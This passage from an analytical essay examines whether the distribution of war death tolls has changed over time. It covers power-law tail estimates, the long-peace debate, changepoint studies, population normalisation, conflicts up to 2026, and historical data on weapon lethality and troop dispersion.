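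Comparing belligerents within the same period avoids that problem but introduces another. Large, rich states have both better weapons and more people to mobilise, so they might fight larger wars for reasons unrelated to their weapons. Leimenstoll and Schienle (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes Under General Conditions*, studied the related problem of whether extreme values of one variable cause extreme values of another. They proved that a hidden common cause with a sufficiently heavy tail can produce a pattern that looks exactly like direct causation. State size is a plausible common cause of this kind, although researchers can at least measure it.

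### How the records can create or hide a change

The calculations so far assume that the data follow a power law above the right threshold and that researchers recorded wars in the same way throughout. Neither assumption is certain, and fairly small departures from them can shift the estimated α by as much as the changes we want to detect.

If the tail does not follow an exact power law, the estimated α depends on where the threshold falls in the distribution. Suppose war sizes are lognormal, with a median of 7,061 deaths and enough spread that a power law fitted above the median has an α of 1.53. If a new weapon then doubles every death toll and the threshold stays at 7,061, the fitted α falls to 1.46, although the shape of the distribution has not changed. If the threshold is doubled too, the fitted α stays at 1.53.

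A change in scale can therefore look like a fatter tail. Li and Peng showed a related problem by simulating data with a constant ξ of 0.25. When they doubled the scale for a tenth of the period, a method that adjusted its threshold daily gave estimates as low as 0.15. Their own method's estimates stayed within 0.03 of the true value.

Keeping a fixed share of the events in each period, such as the largest tenth, lets the threshold rise with the scale. But Quintos and colleagues proved that if the share is too large for the shape of the tail, the probability that their tests falsely reject a constant exponent approaches 1 as the sample grows.

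Historians are more likely to overlook small wars than large ones, especially in earlier periods. Suppose α was always 1.53, but the 19th-century record lacks half the wars with between 7,061 and 20,000 deaths. The estimate for that century would be about 1.44. If the 20th-century record were complete, α would appear to have risen by 0.09, indicating a thinner tail.

Better record-keeping could make the tail look thinner over time, hiding a real increase in fatness of about the same size. The Correlates of War list omits many 19th-century wars outside Europe. If it omitted large and small wars in equal proportion, the gaps would make the estimate of α less precise without biasing it, so the sizes of the missing wars matter more than their number.

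Estimates of α depend on whether a series of campaigns is counted as one war or several. Spagat and colleagues found that in the most extreme case, where each clash is counted as an event instead of each war, α rises from between 1.5 and 1.7 to around 2.5. A data set that recorded whole wars in one century and separate campaigns in the next would show a large change in α solely because its definitions changed.

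Counting one war as several can change the estimate of α. If a war with 100,000 battle deaths among Clauset's 51 large wars were split into ten campaigns of 10,000 each, the estimate would rise from 1.53 to 1.62. In a period with only 25 large wars, the same split would raise it to 1.71.

Splitting the largest war has much less effect. If we counted the Second World War as two wars, with 11 million and 5.6 million battle deaths, α would fall slightly, to 1.51. The estimated tail would be a little fatter because the record would contain two enormous wars instead of one, although the deadliest would be a third smaller.

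## Could the long peace be luck?

The long peace, the scarcity of very large interstate wars since 1945, is the best-known possible change in the distribution of war deaths. It began just as nuclear weapons appeared, and some scholars credit those weapons with preserving it. But it may also be luck, because a heavy-tailed process produces long quiet spells even when the underlying probabilities never change.

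### The claim of decline

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period the "long peace" in a 1986 article. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had gone four decades without fighting each other directly, despite repeated crises. Gaddis credited the simple structure of a world with two superpowers, the fear of nuclear war, and spy satellites that made a surprise attack harder to hide. The political scientist John Mueller argued in *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989) that nuclear weapons had made little difference, and that people in developed countries had turned against major war much as earlier generations had turned against duelling and slavery.

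The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), treated the long peace as part of a much broader decline in violence, including homicide, torture and slavery. In Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015), the economist Michael Spagat lists professional law enforcement, commerce, reason and empathy among Pinker's explanations. In a later book review, Spagat notes that Pinker describes a jagged and reversible decline that came mostly after 1945. On this view, human nature, including its dark side, has stayed largely the same while people's surroundings have changed.

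War deaths fell over the post-war decades. Spagat remarked in a lecture that the fall would look much steeper on a graph that began with the world wars. Cirillo and Taleb accept that conflicts probably became fewer and smaller in the 50 years after the Second World War, but they deny that we can infer anything from this about the risk of another giant war.

### Waiting for a war with five million dead

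Cirillo and Taleb based their argument on the gaps between very large conflicts in their 2,000-year record. The record includes the deaths of civilians as well as soldiers, and mass killing by dictatorships such as Stalin's and Mao's.

| Deaths in the conflict | Average gap (years) | Mean deviation (years) | Average gap with tolls rescaled to the 2015 population (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million or more | 34 | 48 | 13 |
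| 5 million or more | 93 | 114 | 35 |
| 10 million or more | 133 | 137 | 52 |
| 50 million or more | 346 | 326 | 104 |

Sixty years without a conflict that kills more than 5 million people, the span that Cirillo and Taleb considered, is unremarkable because the gaps between such conflicts vary so much. Their mean deviation, the typical distance between a single gap and the average gap, is larger than the average itself. If such conflicts occurred at a constant rate, averaging one every 93 years, the chance of sixty quiet years would be e^(−60/93), or 52%. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the data support neither a change nor the absence of one. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts* (2016), they stated more bluntly that there is no statistical basis for claiming that times are different.

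The result depends heavily on the units. If every toll is rescaled to the 2015 population, the average gap for the same threshold drops to 35 years, and the chance of sixty quiet years is only 18%.

The gaps are also too uneven for a constant rate over 2,000 years. At a constant rate, their mean deviation would be about 74% of the average gap, or 68 years, but it is 114. Early wars missing from the record could explain this, and so could a changing rate. In either case, the average gap in modern times may be shorter than 93 years, which would make the recent quiet more surprising. The 93-year estimate could also be too short, because historians tend to merge campaigns from centuries ago, such as the Mongol invasions, into single conflicts, which makes giant wars look more common in the past than they were.

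### Clauset's simulated histories

Clauset used only interstate wars, whose record is shorter but more consistent. Clauset's simulations keep the real starting years of all 95 wars from 1823 to 2003 but draw each war's size at random from the real sizes. Any quiet spell or cluster of large wars in these artificial histories is therefore due to chance. Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

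| Period | Large wars that began | Average gap | Probability of such a pattern under the stationary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years | 0.107 |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years | 0.622 |

The 0.622 means that 62% of the simulated histories contain a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. The stationary model therefore usually produces a long peace like the real one. It produces a burst of violence like the one around the world wars less often, but not rarely enough to reject the model.

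Clauset's counts also imply that nine large wars began between 1823 and 1913, or about one every ten years. The years since 1940 therefore look much calmer than 1914 to 1939 but only slightly calmer than the 19th century, whose relative quiet ended in the First World War. The true 19th-century rate was probably higher, because the Correlates of War list omits many wars outside Europe.

However, 0.622 is the chance of a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years, while people who believe in the long peace have reasons to expect quiet after 1945 in particular. At the record's average rate of 24 large wars in 181 years, about 8.5 should have begun between 1940 and 2003, and the chance of five or fewer large wars is 15%. At least 38 of the record's 95 wars of all sizes began in those years, and if we hold the starting dates fixed, as Clauset does, the chance falls to about 6%. Both figures overstate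 the evidence for a decline, because scholars singled out this period after seeing how quiet it was.

Clauset concludes that the process that produces wars may have changed after the Second World War, but not dramatically. However, the counts are too small to rule out a dramatic change. Large wars began 0.48 times as often after 1940 as before, and a rough 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.18 to 1.29, so they could have become about five times rarer or somewhat more common.

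Clauset also calculated how long the peace would have to last to become statistically significant. If large wars kept starting once every 12.8 years, it would take about a century after 2003. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

Clauset calls the apparent stability of war a mystery, given how much population, trade and weapons have changed since 1823. One possible explanation is that more wars in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia offset the peace among the European powers. The effect of technology could be hidden in the same way. If weapons made wars deadlier while diplomacy made them rarer, the number of large wars might barely change.

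### How often wars start and how far they escalate

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tried to distinguish such effects in *Only the Dead* (2019) by studying the start of conflicts separately from their escalation.

Braumoeller found no steady decline since 1816 in the rate at which states start conflicts. The clearest drop came with the end of the Cold War, more than four decades after the long peace began. Spagat, who otherwise criticizes Braumoeller's book severely, finds this part rather convincing but adds that Pinker never claimed a steady decline.

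Estimates of this kind depend on the denominator. Clauset warns that dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states can create a decline by itself. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs and 190 states form 17,955, so growth from 50 to 190 states would cut the rate per pair by a factor of almost 15 even if the number of wars each year stayed the same.

To test whether wars have become less likely to escalate, Braumoeller fitted power laws to the sizes of wars before and after the Second World War, and could not reject the hypothesis that the slopes were the same. Equal slopes would mean that a war with 100,000 battle deaths is as likely to reach a million now as it was before. But there have been so few large wars since 1945 that the test could easily miss a substantial change in slope.

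Spagat mainly objects that Braumoeller then treated the two distributions as identical, although they could still differ, for example in scale. Spagat also faults the book for ignoring several papers that found a break in war sizes around 1950 and for extending the fitted curves to wars far larger than any on record.

Braumoeller attributes peaceful periods to international orders such as the Concert of Europe, through which the great powers of the 19th century managed their disputes. If he is right, the risk of war can fall for decades and rise again when an order breaks down. Pinker also accepts that the decline he describes could reverse, so the two accounts are closer than the tone of the debate suggests.

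### Evidence beyond the death counts

Spagat and Pinker have replied to sceptics that failing to reject the hypothesis of no change is not evidence that nothing changed. A thought experiment by Spagat, published by Sense About Science USA, illustrates this. Suppose that wars with more than 10 million dead came once a century on average until 1945, and once every 500 years after that. Anyone who looked only at the dates and sizes of wars would need hundreds of years to notice the change.

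The chance of no such war in the 81 years since 1945 is 44% at the old rate and 85% at the new, lower rate, so the long peace is 1.9 times as likely if the rate fell. Someone who initially gave the two rates equal odds should now give the lower one a 66% probability, and someone who initially gave it 10% should now give it 18%. The long peace is weak evidence of a decline, and most of the disagreement comes from beliefs people hold for other reasons.

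Spagat thinks those other reasons are good, and accuses Cirillo and Taleb of nearly assuming their conclusion. On his reading, they take for granted that one unchanging process produced two millennia of war, from Roman shield formations to nuclear attacks, and accept only new data on wars as evidence against it. Cirillo and Taleb say they assume no single process, and that wars in different centuries had different causes. But the average gap between wars over 2,000 years is informative about the present only if something like the old rate still applies.

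Spagat's other evidence is the spread of democracy, trade, international organisations and human rights. In 2015 Spagat called it far-fetched to think that Europe could descend into another world war, and saw no need to wait a century for the data to confirm that view.

Evidence of this kind is legitimate but hard to weigh. Scholars listed these causes after seeing the peace, and Europe before 1914 also had extensive trade and decades without a general war. The causes can also reverse. Clauset mentions alliances breaking up, democracies becoming autocracies, and economic ties weakening. The decline of such institutions should raise the risk of war if their growth lowered it.

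Some researchers believe this has begun. Bartlett (2026), in *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, quotes an article by UCDP's researchers that links the record number of conflicts between states to the end of the American-led order. Therése Pettersson, who co-wrote the article, told Bartlett that the data cannot tie the increase to particular American policies, and that the trend began before the current administration.

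### The wars up to December 2026

About 244,600 people died in organised violence in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026). PRIO, using the same data, ranks 2025 as the third deadliest year since 1989. In *Conflict Trends*, Rustad (2026) attributes about 153,000 of the deaths to fighting involving at least one state and almost 76,500 to attacks on civilians. Fighting involving states killed more people in the five years to 2025 than in the previous twenty.

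UCDP counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since 1946. But its threshold is low enough that the eight can include border clashes far too small for the Correlates of War list.

The war between Russia and Ukraine caused at least 94,700 deaths in 2025, about 62% of all battle deaths that year. The total since 2022 is much less certain. Meduza's *At least 720,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine by fall 2026* (2026) relies partly on a database that hackers took from Russia's statistics agency, and includes missing soldiers for the first time. Excluding missing soldiers whose deaths are unregistered, the estimate is 490,000. *Russia suffers record troop losses in one day* (Cole, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky said in February 2026 that at least 55,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died in action and many more were missing. Adding the 720,000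 and the 55,000 gives at least 775,000 military dead.

The war in Ethiopia's Tigray region killed hundreds of thousands of people between 2020 and 2022, according to the Times Kuwait article *PRIO report says nearly 245000 people killed in global conflicts during 2025*. In *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*, Davies, Engström and colleagues counted 310,000 deaths worldwide in 2022 and 154,000 in 2023, after the Tigray war had ended.

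In Sudan, the death toll depends heavily on the counting rules. The conflict researcher Paola Vesco and colleagues compare the estimates for 2025 in allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026). ACLED reported around 19,000 deaths, while UCDP reported at least 60,000 from attacks on civilians and more than 10,000 from fighting. Much of the gap comes from the massacres after a paramilitary force captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025. ACLED counts only deaths it can link to a specific incident, but UCDP also accepts a total for a longer period or a wider area. ACLED's figures were low earlier in the war too. *War-time mortality in Sudan* estimates that violence killed about 26,000 people in Khartoum State alone in the first 14 months, more than ACLED had reported for that period.

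The newest large conflict began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Straits Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026) reports that President Trump announced a deal to end the war on 15 June, but *Wie viele US-Soldaten im Iran-Krieg bisher starben* (Natter, 2026) described the attacks as still going on in July. Iranian state media outlet Press TV reported in *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026) that an Iranian official put the dead in Iran at nearly 7,200 for this war and the shorter one in 2025 combined.

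| War | Estimated deaths | Interstate war? | Large by Clauset's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine, since 2022 | At least 775,000 soldiers (Meduza, Cole) | Yes | Yes |
| Tigray, 2020–2022 | Hundreds of thousands (Times Kuwait) | No | Not in the test |
| Sudan, since 2023 | More than 70,000 in 2025 alone (allAfrica) | No | Not in the test |
| Gaza, since 2023 | 14,400 in 2025 alone (Bartlett) | No | Not in the test |
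| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Nearly 7,200 in Iran (Press TV) | Yes | No |

The war in Ukraine is the only large war to add to Clauset's test. For 2004 to 2026, the stationary model predicts about three large interstate wars, and the slower rate of the long peace predicts about 1.8. On these figures there has been one, so by Clauset's measure the long peace has not ended. At the average rate for 1823–2003, the chance of six or fewer large wars between 1940 and 2026 is 6%. Without the war in Ukraine, the count would be five, and the chance of five or fewer is 3%. These percentages also have the problem that scholars chose the starting date with hindsight.

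The size of the war in Ukraine is unremarkable too. Clauset's power law implies an interstate war with at least 775,000 battle deaths about every 43 years. Adding the war in Ukraine to the 51 wars in the tail would lower α only from 1.53 to about 1.52, and using Meduza's lower estimate of that war's deaths gives nearly the same result.

The wars in Tigray, Sudan and Gaza don't affect a test of interstate wars. They would count in a record like Cirillo and Taleb's, but none has killed anywhere near 5 million people. At the average rate in Cirillo and Taleb's record, the chance of going 71 years without a war that deadly is 47%, compared with 52% for 60 years.

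The recent rise in deaths counts against the idea that war is steadily declining. It is much weaker evidence that the risk of giant wars has grown, because five bad years could be chance, just as decades of quiet could be. Battle deaths also remain far below the level of the Second World War, which killed about 2.8 million soldiers a year, roughly 18 times the number in 2025.

The war in Ukraine also illustrates Spagat's point about other evidence. Under Clauset's power law, about a fifth of the wars that reach 775,000 battle deaths go on to match the Second World War's toll. At its average pace so far, the war in Ukraine would take roughly another ninety years to do so. It could reach that toll much sooner if it spread to many more countries or turned nuclear, but estimating the chance of either requires knowing about the governments and weapons involved as well as past death tolls.

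## Did the distribution of war sizes change in the twentieth century?

Clauset showed that an unchanging process could easily have produced the long peace, but that doesn't prove the process never changed. Other researchers have looked for a changepoint by comparing the sizes of wars before and after each possible date, and several place one around 1950. Most of their evidence concerns how often wars begin, how large a typical war is, or how many people died relative to the world's population, and very little concerns the tail exponent.

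### A changed distribution can have the same tail

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same 95 interstate wars as Clauset but modelled all of their sizes, not just the 51 in the tail. Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, give the formula. With one letter changed to avoid confusion with the tail exponent, the share of wars with fewer than z battle deaths is

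F(z) = [u^θ / (1 + u^θ)]^k, where u = (z − 1,000) / μ

μ sets the scale, k mainly shapes the lower part of the distribution, and θ controls the tail. For very large wars, the probability of exceeding z is close to k · u^(−θ), which is a power law with survival exponent θ, so α = 1 + θ.

For each possible date, the researchers fitted the three parameters separately to the wars before and after it, and calculated how probable the data were. The data were most probable with 1950, the year the Korean War began. The researchers then simulated how much the best date would vary by chance, and found that 1939 and 1965 were also likely.

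All three parameters can differ between the two periods, so the break in 1950 could come from a change in any of them. A fall in μ would make every war smaller, and a fall in k would make large wars rarer, but neither would change α.

This distinction seems to matter when wars before and after 1945 are compared. In a 2018 blog post for the University of Oslo, Nils Lid Hjort, one of the three researchers, fitted a smooth curve to the wars in each period and found that the median fell from 11,808 battle deaths to 5,330. Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, fitted power laws to the tails of the same two groups and got almost identical exponents, 1.54 and 1.55. If every war had shrunk by the same ratio as the median, wars of any given large size would be about 1.5 times rarer, but the tail would keep its shape. But the later exponent is based on only about 17 wars, so the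 close match is partly luck.

Hjort also searched for a break in the exponent, α, using only the 51 wars above Clauset's threshold. The best estimate for the date of the break was February 1965, the start of the main phase of the Vietnam War in the Correlates of War data. α was 1.45 for the 37 wars before the break and 1.93 for the 14 after it, which would mean a much thinner tail. About 11% of wars above the threshold would reach a million battle deaths if α were 1.45, compared with 1% if it were 1.93.

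Hjort reported a p-value of 0.007 for the difference, but the evidence for this break is weaker than that. A likelihood-ratio test on the same figures gives a p-value of 0.03, even if we treat the date as though Hjort had chosen it in advance. The test statistic is 4.7, and it would need to be about 8.7 to be significant at the 5% level after a search for the best date. Hjort's own general checks for a change were not significant at that level either, and Hjort acknowledged that the range of plausible dates for the break is very wide.

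The result also depends heavily on a few wars. The Korean War, with 910,084 battle deaths, falls before the break. Counting it in the later group would lower that group's α from 1.93 to 1.75.

Cunen and Hjort tried to narrow down the date using the frequency of the word "anti-war" in millions of digitised books. They reasoned that attitudes to war may have changed along with its deadliness. The word's frequency alone pointed to 1962. Combining it with the battle deaths moved the estimate from 1950 to 1965, even when they gave the books only a fifth of the weight. As Cunen and Hjort acknowledge, combining the two series works only if both changed at the same time for the same reason. Protests against the Vietnam War would have made the word more common in the 1960s regardless of any change in the sizes of wars.

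### Searching for any number of breaks

In *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) looked for changes in the distribution of war sizes without assuming a particular curve or a single break. They analysed all four Correlates of War lists, which include civil and colonial wars, and separately analysed Kristian Gleditsch's list, which fills some of the gaps outside Europe.

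Their algorithm divides the record into segments and checks how well one distribution describes the wars in each, with extra weight on the largest. Adding segments always improves the fit, so the algorithm applies a penalty for each break. The researchers set this penalty in two ways. The first, mBIC, uses a fixed formula. With the second, CROPS, they tried a range of penalties and chose the number of breaks beyond which more would improve the fit only slightly.

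They first tested the method on simulated power laws. Each of 1,000 trials had 600 wars, with an α of 2.05 for the first half and 2.55 for the second. Many standard methods failed, and one method reported 50 to 60 breaks when there was a single true break. The new algorithm with CROPS did best, but only about 32% of the breaks it reported were within eight wars (roughly three years in the historical record) of the true one. With mBIC the figure was 17%.

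Both penalties produced many false alarms when the simulated exponent never changed. CROPS found three or more breaks in about 64% of trials. It selects the sharpest bend in a curve, even when the curve is nearly flat. mBIC found at least one break in about 45% of trials, compared with a false alarm rate of 5% for a conventional test.

Fagan and colleagues therefore had high confidence in a break only if it appeared under both penalties. This helps, but the two penalties use the same data and measure of fit, so one chance cluster of large wars can produce a false break under both.

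In the Correlates of War data, breaks appeared in 1913 and 1946 under both penalties. Fagan and colleagues call the period between those dates the "great violence". In Gleditsch's list, the candidates were around 1840, 1912, 1936, 1946 and 1994, but none appeared under both penalties. When the researchers divided each war's deaths by the world population, the 1994 break did appear under both. Across all the lists and subsets, a break in the 1990s appeared often and one in the 1830s less often. As a check on the method, the researchers also examined wars between non-state groups and found the pattern their simulations produce when nothing changes.

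The University of York's *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020) presents the 1990s break as the start of a more peaceful period. But the war lists end in 2007, so they omit the wars in Tigray and Ukraine.

Fagan and colleagues treat a break as evidence that the exponent changed. This was true in their simulations because they varied only the exponent. In the real record, a change in scale or in the mix of wars could also lead their method to detect a break. Colonial wars largely ended with decolonisation, and civil wars, which seldom become very large, grew more common. The pooled distribution could therefore have changed even if each type of war had kept the same distribution of sizes.

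### Should deaths be divided by world population?

The strongest statistical evidence that wars have become smaller comes from measuring them relative to world population. Spagat and van Weezel measured the 574 civil and interstate wars on Gleditsch's list in battle deaths per 100,000 people worldwide. For each size, they calculated the share of wars up to 1945 that were at least that large. They then calculated the chance of seeing as few such wars after 1945 as actually occurred if the risk had stayed the same.

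Three of the 362 wars up to 1945 killed at least 52 people per 100,000: the two world wars and the American Civil War. None of the 212 later wars did. If the risk had stayed at 3/362 per war, the chance of seeing no such war among those 212 would be 17%. But 3/362 is itself an estimate based on only three wars. If all 574 wars were placed in random order, the chance that the three largest would all fall among the first 362 would be 25%.

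Spagat and van Weezel could not reject the hypothesis of no change at any war size when they divided the data at 1945. When they divided it at 1950 instead, they could reject the hypothesis for a wide range of sizes, often at the 1% level. This moved the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War into the earlier period, which then contained the eight largest wars relative to population. Trying a second date makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance. The result weakened when they left out civil wars, probably because fewer wars remained, and it disappeared when they used absolute deaths.

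Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found a similar contrast with a Bayesian method, which gives a probability of decline instead of a yes-or-no result. For each year from 1859 to 1970, van Weezel used the earlier wars to estimate the share of wars above various sizes, then updated the estimate with the later wars. The probability of decline is the chance that the updated share is lower.

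| Measure of size | Highest average probability of decline | When |
|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths | 0.37 | After the Second World War |
| Battle deaths relative to world population | Above 0.66 | 1947 |

Van Weezel treats 0.66 as the threshold for calling a decline likely, following guidelines for the UN's climate reports. The average probability of 0.37 is slightly too low because one of the nine minimum sizes it covers is 1,000 deaths. Every war on the list is at least that large, so the probability of decline at that size is always zero. Without that size, the average is about 0.42. The method also understates change in general, because it includes the earlier wars in both of the estimates it compares.

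*Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter by Williams in an online textbook, uses records of individual military confrontations between 1816 and 2014, which Williams added up into wars. Total deaths per war showed no trend, but deaths fell relative to the world population, the population of the countries at war and the number of soldiers in their armies. Armies grow more slowly than populations, so population growth alone is a less convincing explanation for the fall in deaths per soldier.

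Williams averaged the logarithms of the death tolls, arguing that their distribution is close enough to a bell curve for ordinary statistics to apply. That average describes a typical war, so it could fall if most wars became smaller, even if the chance of an enormous one stayed the same.

People who favour dividing war deaths by world population want to know the risk that war poses to a randomly chosen person. Spagat and colleagues use homicide as a comparison. In 2018 India had more than 12 times as many homicides as El Salvador but less than a sixteenth of its homicide rate, and the count and the rate are useful for different questions.

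The objection to dividing deaths by world population is that it makes a constant number of deaths look like a decline. A war that killed a million people would have killed 102 of every 100,000 people alive in 1800, 40 in 1950 and 14 in 2010. If wars kept the same distribution of absolute sizes, with an α of 1.53, population growth alone would make wars above any given death rate about 1.7 times as rare in 2010 as in 1950.

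Much of the disagreement is about how population growth should affect war. Richardson's theory implied that if people's tendency to fight stayed the same, the number of wars should grow with population. He saw little growth in the number of wars and cautiously took this as a hopeful sign. On that view, flat totals are evidence that the tendency to fight has declined. But if the size of a war depends mainly on how many soldiers and weapons governments can field, there is less reason to expect death tolls to rise with population.

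We can't learn much about the shape of the tail from either view. Over a short period the world population is roughly constant, so dividing by it shrinks every war by about the same factor and leaves α unchanged. Over a long period the population grows, so dividing by it shrinks later wars more than earlier ones, and this alone can produce a break. Fagan and colleagues suspected that this caused one break they found in the 1950s, and their simulations showed that dividing by population can also hide a real break. A fall in deaths per person can therefore mean that individual risk has fallen without being evidence that the largest wars have become relatively less common.

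### Fewer wars, but not smaller ones

The analysis of Project Mars by Spagat, Fagan and van Weezel provides much stronger evidence of a change, but in how often wars began. An average of 1.34 conventional wars began each year from 1800 to 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did, and the probability of so few is below 0.01%. A Bayesian version of the test gave a 91% probability of a decline, or 79% with only 1900 to 1950 as the baseline.

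The evidence of a slowdown is weaker for larger wars. The median war in the whole period had 4,178 soldiers killed in action. Of the wars above that median, 28 began after 1950, compared with about 40 expected at the old rate (p ≈ 0.03). For the largest quarter of wars, Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a slowdown, but they point out that their test could easily miss one. Even for wars above the median, it would detect a real 30% fall in the onset rate less than half the time.

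The figures also imply that about 57% of the wars that began after 1950 were larger than the overall median, compared with 48% of earlier wars. Hjort found the opposite in the Correlates of War list, where the median halved after 1945. Whether typical wars grew or shrank thus depends on which wars a dataset includes and the year at which researchers split it.

Going by the low estimates of soldiers killed in action, wars that killed more than 100,000 soldiers were as frequent after 1950 as before. There were ten in the 151 years up to 1950 and four in the 61 years after, or 6.6 per century in both periods. But within the earlier period, the rate differed greatly between the 19th century and the years from 1900 to 1950.

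| Period | Wars per year | Wars with more than 100,000 killed in action | Such wars per century | Share of all wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1899 | 1.50 | 3 | 3.0 | 2% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.04 | 7 | 13.7 | 13% |
| 1951–2011 | 0.80 | 4 | 6.6 | 8% |

### Why would a steady effect reverse?

If technological progress steadily fattened the tail, α would keep falling as weapons improved. A violent period from about 1910 to 1950, followed by a calmer one with far more powerful weapons, doesn't fit that pattern. A steady effect large enough to outweigh everything else is therefore unlikely, though other changes could hide a smaller one.

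Comparing the 19th century with the years after 1950, leaving out the violent period between them, could reveal a smaller effect. In Project Mars, the share of wars with more than 100,000 killed in action rose from 2% to 8%. But there were only seven such wars in the two periods combined, so an increase at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Even a real increase would not necessarily mean that α fell. Smaller wars became much rarer, which raises the share of large ones, and an increase in scale would also raise it.

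Other comparisons between these two periods depend on the dataset. In Project Mars, deaths per year after 1950 were somewhat under 1.5 times the 19th-century level, while in the Correlates of War interstate list they were just over three times that level. Much of the difference comes from 19th-century wars that the interstate list leaves out. A researcher who used only that list could mistake the effect of these omissions for an effect of modern weapons.

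The effect of technology could also have changed direction. Van Weezel chose the years to search based on research into army sizes. That research found that armies grew from about 1859, as railways made it easier to mobilise and supply them, and shrank from about 1970, as guided missiles improved. If war sizes followed army sizes, we would expect the deadliest wars between those dates. This explanation fits the rise after 1910 better than the fall around 1950, which came two decades before armies began to shrink.

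Spagat and colleagues give a political explanation for a break in 1950. In Korea, each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country and failed, with terrible losses. The researchers cite historians who argue that the war taught the superpowers to keep their conflicts limited, and the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that American leaders had barely considered limited war before then. This history is a reason besides the death tolls to place a break in 1950, but the researchers looked for it after they had identified that year statistically.

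A political change of this kind could conceal a fatter tail. Suppose that after 1950 wars began 40% less often, as in Project Mars, while technology lowered α from 1.53 to 1.43. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, the number of wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths would fall by about a fifth, but the expected number as deadly as the Second World War would rise by about a third, from 0.46 to roughly 0.6 per century. Sixty years of data would most likely contain fewer large wars and no world war, which would look like a decline.

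## What has technology done to the deadliness of war so far?

Clauset could not distinguish the interstate wars of 1823 to 2003 from what an unchanging process would produce, even though the world's population grew about sixfold in that period and armies went from muskets and horses to jets and guided missiles. He has no explanation for this. Death tolls alone can't show whether better weapons fattened the tail while political changes made wars rarer. Another approach is to examine how each technology changed the number of people killed.

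Part of the puzzle may come from the data. As Spagat points out in *The Decline of Conventional War*, the 19th century has the lowest rate of new wars in the Correlates of War list of interstate wars but the highest in Project Mars. Gaps in the Correlates of War list can therefore make a real decline look like stability. The tests could also be too weak to detect anything but a very large change in α.

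As Clauset suggests, several large changes may also have cancelled each other out. The main candidates are deadlier weapons, more scattered armies, better medicine, larger populations and mass conscription.

### Deadlier weapons, emptier battlefields

The military historian Trevor Dupuy tried to measure how deadly weapons had become. *Handbook on Ground Forces Attrition in Modern Warfare* (Dupuy, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, 1986) lists a "theoretical lethality index" for weapons from swords to hydrogen bombs. The index estimates how many casualties a weapon could cause in an hour if its targets stood one to a square metre. Hand-to-hand weapons score 23, an 18th-century flintlock 43, a First World War machine gun 3,463 and a 155 mm gun of the Second World War about 1.2 million.

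Real casualties rose far less than the index, and Dupuy's main explanation is that soldiers spread out.

| War | Area held by 100,000 troops (km²) | Total index of their weapons (millions) | Index per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiquity | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Napoleonic Wars | 20 | 5.5 | 0.27 |
| American Civil War | 26 | 14.3 | 0.55 |
| First World War | 250 | 233 | 0.94 |
| Second World War | 2,750 | 1,281 | 0.47 |
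| Arab–Israeli war, 1973 | 3,500 | 1,650 | 0.47 |

Between antiquity and 1973, an army's firepower rose 825-fold, but the area it occupied rose 3,500-fold. An army's daily losses in battle fell as a share of its troops. Around 1630, the winning side typically lost 15% in a day and the losing side 30%, while American divisions in the Second World War lost 1.2% a day.

A safer day of battle did not always mean a safer war, because the number of days grew.

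| US ground forces | Casualties per day of battle | Casualties per year in the war zone |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican War, 1846–1848 | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| Civil War, 1861–1865 | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| First World War, 1918 | 4.0% | 52.9% |
| Second World War, 1942–1945 | 1.2% | 17.8% |
| Korean War, 1950–1953 | 0.9% | 14.7% |

Before the 20th century most battles lasted a day or less, with weeks or months between them. In the First World War troops could be under fire for months. For an American soldier, a day of battle in that war was less than a third as dangerous as one in the Civil War, but a year at the front was more than twice as dangerous.

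Dispersion slowed the daily growth of death tolls, but it may also have made wars harder to end. An army that loses a fifth of its men in a day has to stop fighting, while one that loses 1% a day can continue for as long as its government sends replacements. Because α depends on the ratio of the death toll's growth rate to the rate at which wars stop, dispersion could have made the tail fatter or thinner.

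The causal evidence for Dupuy's account is weaker than the table suggests. Lawrence (1996), in *The Effects of Dispersion on Combat*, examined 605 engagements and found that the number of soldiers per kilometre of front barely changed between 1600 and the American Civil War, yet daily losses were lower in the Civil War than in the Napoleonic Wars. Lawrence also tried to write a formula linking dispersion to casualties but could not get it to fit the data at all. Soldiers had also begun to fight from further away and to use cover, and Lawrence could not separate the effects of these changes from those of dispersion. After 1815, daily losses mostly fell as dispersion increased, but nobody has shown how much of the fall dispersion caused.

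The two researchers even disagree about the conoidal bullet, which Dupuy thought had the greatest immediate effect of any weapon. Adopted in the mid-19th century, it raised the effective range of an infantryman's gun from under 200 metres to over 1,000. Dupuy and colleagues report that casualty rates doubled for about a decade and that artillery's share of casualties fell from nearly half to about a tenth. Artillery later regained its place, mainly because the field telephone let gunners fire from behind a hill while an observer directed them. A study that tracked only weapons would miss the telephone's effect.

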